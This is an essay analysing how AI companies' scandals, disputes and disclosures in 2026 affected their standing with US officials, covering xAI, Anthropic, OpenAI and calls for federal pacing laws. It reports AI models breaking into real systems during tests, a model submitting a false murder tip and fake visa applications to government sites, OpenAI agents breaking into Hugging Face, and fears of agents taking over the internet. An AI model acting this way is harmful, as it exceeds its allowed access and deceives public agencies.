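The Senate responded to the images on 13 January by unanimously passing a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. It had passed such a bill once before, in 2024. But some American politicians defended X against foreign regulators. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, threatened sanctions against Britain if it banned the site, and the Wall Street Journal reported in April that the Justice Department had refused to help the French investigation.

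The same pictures thus had very different results for xAI in Europe and the United States. European regulators had more power over harmful content, and many European leaders already disliked Musk for supporting far-right parties. In Washington he had friends in government, and his commercial position grew stronger in February when his rocket company, SpaceX, which the Pentagon depends on for launches, bought xAI.

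It is harder to show that xAI lost influence over rules on catastrophic risk, even in Europe. In 2025, before the scandal, the company signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. The chapter it signed covers catastrophic risk, but signing did not require regulators' goodwill. The later investigations of X don't show whether the Commission listened to xAI any less on catastrophic risk.

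### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon approved Claude for classified work before any rival's model. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either use, that the law already limited both, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may legally buy. The dispute was more about who would decide on future uses than about the military's plans for that year.

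Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was essential to national security, while the second implied it was a danger.

When Amodei refused, Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude, got six months to replace it. The Pentagon then made the designation, using powers that Congress had created mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military equipment.

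On the night of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, while families were suing it over deaths linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI said that its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful use. If OpenAI was right about its contract, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits but objected to a supplier that insisted on enforcing its own.

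Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case, giving weight to the military's needs in wartime. These preliminary rulings let Anthropic work with civilian agencies again but kept it out of Pentagon contracts.

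Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store just after Trump's order, partly because people angry with OpenAI were switching. The new downloads gave Anthropic little platform power, since the order did not threaten anyone's personal access to Claude.

Anthropic benefited more from officials' need for its technology than from public sympathy. In April the company announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the announcement among Trump officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary.

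The same abilities gave the government a reason to restrict Anthropic's products. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, lists a "White House shutdown" among the company's events in the first half of the year. By 1 July the government had lifted export controls on Mythos and another model, Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*. Anthropic gained access to officials because its technology was dangerous enough to matter, but that did not make them friendly. In September Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

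### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to a mistake in an outside company's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. Further disclosures in October caused more trouble because they involved the government's websites.

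In one test on 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found that their system had marked the tip as spam, so investigators had never received it.

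Anthropic also told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The practical harm was therefore small, but Anthropic's models had sent false information through a State Department website and a police tip site, and the company took weeks or months to notice.

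Officials were angriest about the delay. Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents. Anthropic told federal officials about them on 8 October and published its report the next evening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies after it finished reviewing the incidents.

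Both accounts may be accurate. The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new task force on AI, said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, around the time Amodei met Trump. Amodei may not have known about them yet, or he may have wanted to check the facts before alarming a president. If he did know, an early warning with few details would have served Anthropic better, because an official who hears about a problem two weeks late will wonder what else the company is still reviewing.

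Anthropic volunteered the facts, unlike the driverless-taxi company Cruise, which left out the worst part of a crash when it briefed regulators. The Philadelphia police would probably never have noticed the tip if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. But Anthropic published the report on a Friday evening, when few people read the news. Curi writes that regulators suspect AI companies of timing such posts to protect their planned share sales, though inexperience is another explanation.

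The task force responded that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, but gave no deadline or penalty. Anthropic's disclosure had prompted a new demand on the whole industry, much as Grok's images had in Britain. The company says it is working with the task force on the reporting process. Anthropic had kept its access to government, but had also given officials a reason to doubt what it told them.

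Companies also have an incentive to look less carefully for misbehaviour, so that they have less to report. The Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. A company that reports an incident promptly may therefore be giving evidence to an agency that is preparing to investigate it.

### The draft bill

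A week after those disclosures, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It angered the company's usual allies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the main provisions:

- **Stopping a model.** The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. No other agency or official could suspend one.
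- **Size of the danger.** The threat would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Independent evaluators.** AI companies could pay the people who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would report an imminent risk within 72 hours.
- **Preemption.** Federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

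The threshold of 50 deaths drew the worst headline, although Anthropic had taken it from California's law. CSIS found thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths in all current American bills on the subject. In California's law, the threshold helps define the risks that a company must plan for, but it does not have to be crossed before anyone can act. In Anthropic's draft, it would limit when the government could stop a model, so a danger that threatened 40 lives would not be enough.

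Critics saw the court procedure as a more serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and defend the decision afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. That worry is reasonable, since Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic. Such protection would also serve Anthropic's interests, because the government had recently restricted its models.

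Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the clause barring every other agency from suspending a model, unless officials could block foreign access to a model but not stop its release at home. Whether they could matters because export controls were the tool the government had used.

Preemption caused the most distrust. Curi lists it among the reasons officials were irritated with Anthropic, because the company had broadly opposed preemption before. Cimino said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. Offering some preemption could therefore be necessary to get any law passed.

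Whether this was a change of position depends on how strong the draft's federal standard was. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. It finds Anthropic's version much weaker, partly because it set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If the critics read the draft correctly, Anthropic was offering to give up state laws without getting the strong federal standard it had always demanded in return.

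Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He called the draft a starting point for discussion, written because policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill.

That request shows how much access Anthropic still had. Hashim notes that the company has long justified building advanced AI partly by saying that a leading developer gets "a seat at the table" in Washington, where it can argue for strong rules. In October Anthropic had that access, and even a chance to shape the text of a law, but what it asked for damaged its standing.

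### Which explanation fits

OpenAI is a useful third case, because it faced the same demand from the Pentagon in the same weeks.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer record by February 2026 | Grok's sexualised images | Lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT | No comparable scandal |
| Ties to Trump | Musk was his largest donor in 2024 | Its president gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting him | Amodei had backed Kamala Harris |
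| Pentagon's wording on lawful use | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Classified work under the new terms | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies' consumer records predict the wrong result in every column, so they did not decide which companies the Pentagon would work with. They may still have had some influence that stronger factors hid, as the brief removal of Grok from the civilian deal in 2025 suggests.

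Party ties are consistent with the table, and Trump's insult suggests that they affected how far he went. But the government had worked with Anthropic for a year after he returned to office, when Amodei's politics were already well known, and the dispute began over a contract term. Party hostility better explains why the government then tried to drive Anthropic out of its supply chain instead of just ending the contract.

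Musk's friendship with the president does not fully explain xAI's access to government. xAI's first military contract did not depend on it, since the two men fell out publicly in June 2025 and were still quarrelling when the Pentagon awarded the contract the following month. Later that summer, the White House ordered Grok restored to the civilian deal. The friendship may have mattered more by January 2026, after they had made up.

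In February, Hegseth chose to lose Claude rather than accept Anthropic's conditions, even though Claude was so useful to the Pentagon that replacing it would take six months. In April, Mythos gave officials a reason to talk to Amodei again, although neither his politics nor the company's terms had changed. A useful product seems to be a more reliable way to get officials to listen to a company than to get them to accept its terms.

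Doubts about Anthropic's candour can't explain the Pentagon dispute, which came seven months before anyone accused the company of hiding incidents. They do help explain the administration's anger in October. But officials were also tired of AI executives' warnings, and some of the people who accused Anthropic of disclosing too little about its incidents also thought its chief executive talked too much about other subjects. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, complained that month about Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi found similar impatience with OpenAI.

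Comparing two companies can't separate these explanations, and adding OpenAI barely helps. The companies that accepted the Pentagon's wording also had generous donors to Trump, so the table would look the same whether contract terms or political ties mattered more. All the decisions came from one administration, mostly from a few officials who talk to one another. The comparison does show that a developer can keep its access to government after a bad consumer scandal. To find out whether scandals usually reduce access, researchers would need to compare a developer that had a scandal with one that didn't, both on similar terms with the president and willing to sign the same contract.

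## The AI companies' appeal for federal limits in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked the US government to limit how fast they could develop their own technology. Many officials doubted their motives, and by early December Congress had passed no such law. Congress ignores most requests, so its inaction alone doesn't show that the companies had lost influence. A more useful comparison is with the response Sam Altman got in 2023, before anyone had sued OpenAI over a death linked to ChatGPT and before AI investors had set up super PACs.

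### Altman's welcome in 2023

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models, set safety standards for them and require independent audits. The senators were friendly. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he couldn't recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". John Kennedy, a Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules.

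Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a proposal for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They suggested an agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, three years before OpenAI campaigned for a comparable limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar".

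Congress passed no such law in 2023 either. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July, and in October Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which Donald Trump later rescinded. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but little followed, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senators liked Altman in 2023, yet Congress passed no binding rules, so distrust is unlikely to be the main reason it passed none in 2026.

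Some of the later distrust came from OpenAI's lobbying. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models, according to the Washington Post. An official who remembered both hearings had reason to doubt OpenAI in 2026, apart from anything ChatGPT had done to its users.

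### From the break-in to the White House accord

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

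Dario Amodei had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. On 12 September he called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this process could advance faster than companies' ability to control it. Second, the break-in made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

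Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each one safe, and he set out three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support.
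- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

He accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

The other companies backed Dario Amodei within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Altman added that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

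Washington's response was mixed. Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, mostly deferred to the White House. But John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said he had spoken with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on the night of the warning about a bill they were working on.

Congress already had drafts to work from. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models.

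The companies disagreed about what Congress should do. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would leave the industry to police itself. A senator who fully trusted both OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had to choose between their positions.

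On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with Amodei, Musk, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Nvidia. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to test them and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies already did some of this or had promised it before. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would never "stifle the growth" of AI.

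Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had excellent access that day, including lunch with the president. But Amodei left with unenforceable promises, when he had wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.

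### The proposals of 30 November

OpenAI planned its next campaign for the weeks after the midterm elections. Chris Lehane told *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that the company would press Congress for mandatory safeguards, which he called "speed limits", on the most powerful systems. It would also offer agreements to communities near its data centres, which it wanted people to call "AI compute campuses", and propose ways to help workers whose jobs AI disrupted. These additions suggest OpenAI knew its political problems went well beyond safety.

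Both companies published proposals on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases.

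Amodei wanted the federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also said that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it had carelessly caused. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, was less specific. It proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits would change over time. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a well-behaved AI if it were far beyond their understanding. But they also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

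Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Downes's commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a duty to prove safeguards could stop a release. But the limits can always be changed, so they are a weak promise until somebody outside the companies decides when to change them.

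Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for government action that week. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen pointed out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

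### Why officials resisted

In October Curi asked members of Congress and administration officials about the AI companies' chief executives and found that both parties were losing patience with the executives. The table combines the reasons they gave with those other officials gave that autumn.

| Reason | Who gave it | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm | Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat | Wants his party to "protect workers and kids" |
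| Alarming rhetoric | Senator Bernie Moreno, Republican | Accused Amodei of wanting to "wreak havoc" on public debate |
| Failure to explain AI's benefits | Senator John Curtis, Republican | Said AI companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" |
| Rich executives deciding what is safe | Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat | Said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe |
| Ties to Trump | Murphy | Said Americans hate seeing him "cozying up to tech billionaires" |
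| Jobs, data centres and political spending | Murphy | Wants Democrats to campaign on all three |
| Safety incidents | Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Opened an investigation of OpenAI's break-in |
| Regulatory capture | David Sacks, a Trump adviser | Said Amodei's plan favoured large companies |
| Competition with China | Trump | Said there would be no "second place" |

Consumer harm hardly features. Nobody in Curi's article mentioned the deaths linked to ChatGPT, and Murphy mentioned children only as part of a longer list. But this is weak evidence that consumer scandals did no damage. Curi was writing about how executives talk, so her sources naturally complained about that. Murphy gave most of the other reasons in a single statement about how Democrats could win votes, which doesn't show how much each one mattered to him. Khanna's distrust of billionaires could also have come partly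 from consumer scandals.

The complaint about rhetoric is awkward for a company that believes its own warnings, because it can satisfy its critics only by warning them less. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that sensational claims about AI in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable. By autumn, senators were making a similar complaint about him. But they were also annoyed that executives promised prosperity and predicted disaster in the same appearance, a problem a company could fix without hiding any danger.

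Safety incidents gave officials a reason for doubt that was directly relevant to catastrophic risk. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had foreseeably led to it. By then the Federal Trade Commission was developing its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's public warnings may count against it in such a case, because it can't easily call a danger unforeseeable after describing it. Its lawyers may therefore want it to issue fewer warnings.

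Some of the resistance had nothing to do with the companies. Trump objected to almost any limit on AI, whoever proposed it. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, doubted that a Congress that couldn't pass a budget would manage to regulate AI, and the Democrat Mark Warner said that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". Hawley and Murphy might have supported strict rules because they distrusted the companies, and the people who distrust a company are often not the ones who oppose regulating it.

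### What the public objects to

Public opinion gave the companies little protection. Curi cites an ABC News poll in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society, and says that OpenAI's efforts to promote the technology's benefits had so far failed.

Older surveys give some idea of why people worry. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among people who thought AI posed a high risk to society, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that it weakens human skills and relationships. In an earlier Pew survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Those worries are about what happens when the technology works as intended, so even a company with no scandals could face them.

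Opposition to data centres is more local. Rugaber and colleagues describe it as bipartisan. At the White House meeting, Trump said the companies had agreed to reduce energy costs or give more money to local schools. People who oppose a data centre near their home may never have used the chatbot it runs, but their anger can still add to the associative risk for a politician who appears with the company's chief executive.

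Most of these surveys are about AI in general, so they can't show whether people trust Anthropic more than OpenAI. The best evidence that people distinguish between the companies comes from early 2026, when many customers switched from ChatGPT to Claude after the two companies' disputes over military work and political donations. But these were chatbot users who followed the news. Voters who dislike data centres or fear for their jobs have less reason to care which company is responsible, as do politicians who campaign against the whole industry.

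A better consumer record doesn't seem to have helped much in Congress either. Anthropic had no scandal comparable to the deaths linked to ChatGPT, yet neither it nor OpenAI got the federal law it wanted. The comparison is crude because the companies wanted different laws and Anthropic had its own disputes with the administration.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, made two arguments about regulatory capture. In September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. In response to Amodei's second essay, he argued that large companies could absorb the fixed cost of the proposed rules, while businesses making many small custom models could not.

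The companies partly met the September challenge to their sincerity. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators, postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. However, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast both companies were spending their investors' money. If so, a limit that also applied to competitors would help them financially, and their willingness to accept it would prove little about their sincerity.

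A company that fears its technology may still have a good reason not to slow down much alone, because its rivals would overtake it and the most dangerous models would then come from companies that cared less about safety. Amodei argued that only a law could make everyone comply. Voluntary restraint is a useful test of sincerity, but even a sincere company may think it can delay by only six weeks.

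Sacks's later argument would hold even if every warning were honest, because rules that protect the public can also protect established companies. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting small developers from the main duties, as California did in SB 53. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. An exemption could leave those models without any rules.

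People who worry about too much distrust point out that the companies know things nobody else does. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can't be safely released, according to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed impractical amounts of computing power, but outsiders could not have tested the models without access to them. If lawmakers dismiss all such reports as marketing, they may learn of a danger only after it has done harm.

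Others think distrust of the companies is useful. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump foolish for opposing regulation but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, told Lehane that OpenAI's policy ideas were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. On this view, companies have every right to describe a danger, but their preferred law isn't necessarily the best one, even though they understand the danger best.

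Anthropic's proposals offer some support for this. Critics attacked the preemption clause in the draft bill it circulated in October, and by 30 November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had opposed broad preemption before the draft, so it might have returned to that position anyway, but the timing suggests that the critics' suspicion improved the proposal.

Lawmakers can also believe a company's warning without accepting its remedy, and some did. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. California didn't have to trust OpenAI to take up its idea. About two weeks after the state sued the company, its attorney general and a state senator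 introduced a bill to create AI "speed limits", CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports. Lehane had been promoting that phrase for a month.

The White House gave the companies a hearing, a lunch and a signing ceremony, but no binding limits. The officials who welcomed the chief executives most warmly therefore did less about the danger than some of the officials who were suing or investigating them. Distrust mainly threatened the companies' power to shape the rules, but their warning still reached people who could act on it.

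### Who else could give the warning

Independent evaluators are the most obvious alternative. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, investigated the July break-in, and Amodei relied on its account in his first essay. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models.

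A company that decides whether to admit evaluators can also choose what they see, and may not invite harsh critics back. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Even so, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision after the financial crisis, he found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who spend years in an AI company's offices, among people they like and may later want to work for, could become deferential too.

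Employees know more than most evaluators, and they often act against their own financial interest when they ask for slower progress, since many own shares in their company. That makes the July letter hard to dismiss as a bid for profit. The letter also brought pacing into public debate more than six weeks before Amodei's essay. But a letter is easier to ignore than evidence such as the internal documents Frances Haugen had when she testified about Facebook. Most AI employees would risk their jobs or a lawsuit by publishing such evidence. Under exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. California now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if the law covers the information they have.

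Academics have less at stake in any one company's success, but they usually can't examine a model before its release, and they don't all agree. Two professors at the University of Southern California gave Rugaber and colleagues different views of the White House accord. Shri Narayanan thought it balanced innovation and regulation, while Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. Because experts disagree, a senator who wants to delay can easily find one who recommends it.

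Academics can still help lawmakers separate a company's evidence from its interests. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, testified beside Altman in May 2023 and, like him, asked for a new agency and independent reviews. When a critic and a chief executive recommend the same thing, lawmakers have less reason to suspect that the executive is misleading them. Academics and evaluators would need a legal right to see unreleased models to help lawmakers judge companies' evidence about them, and only a legislature can provide that right.
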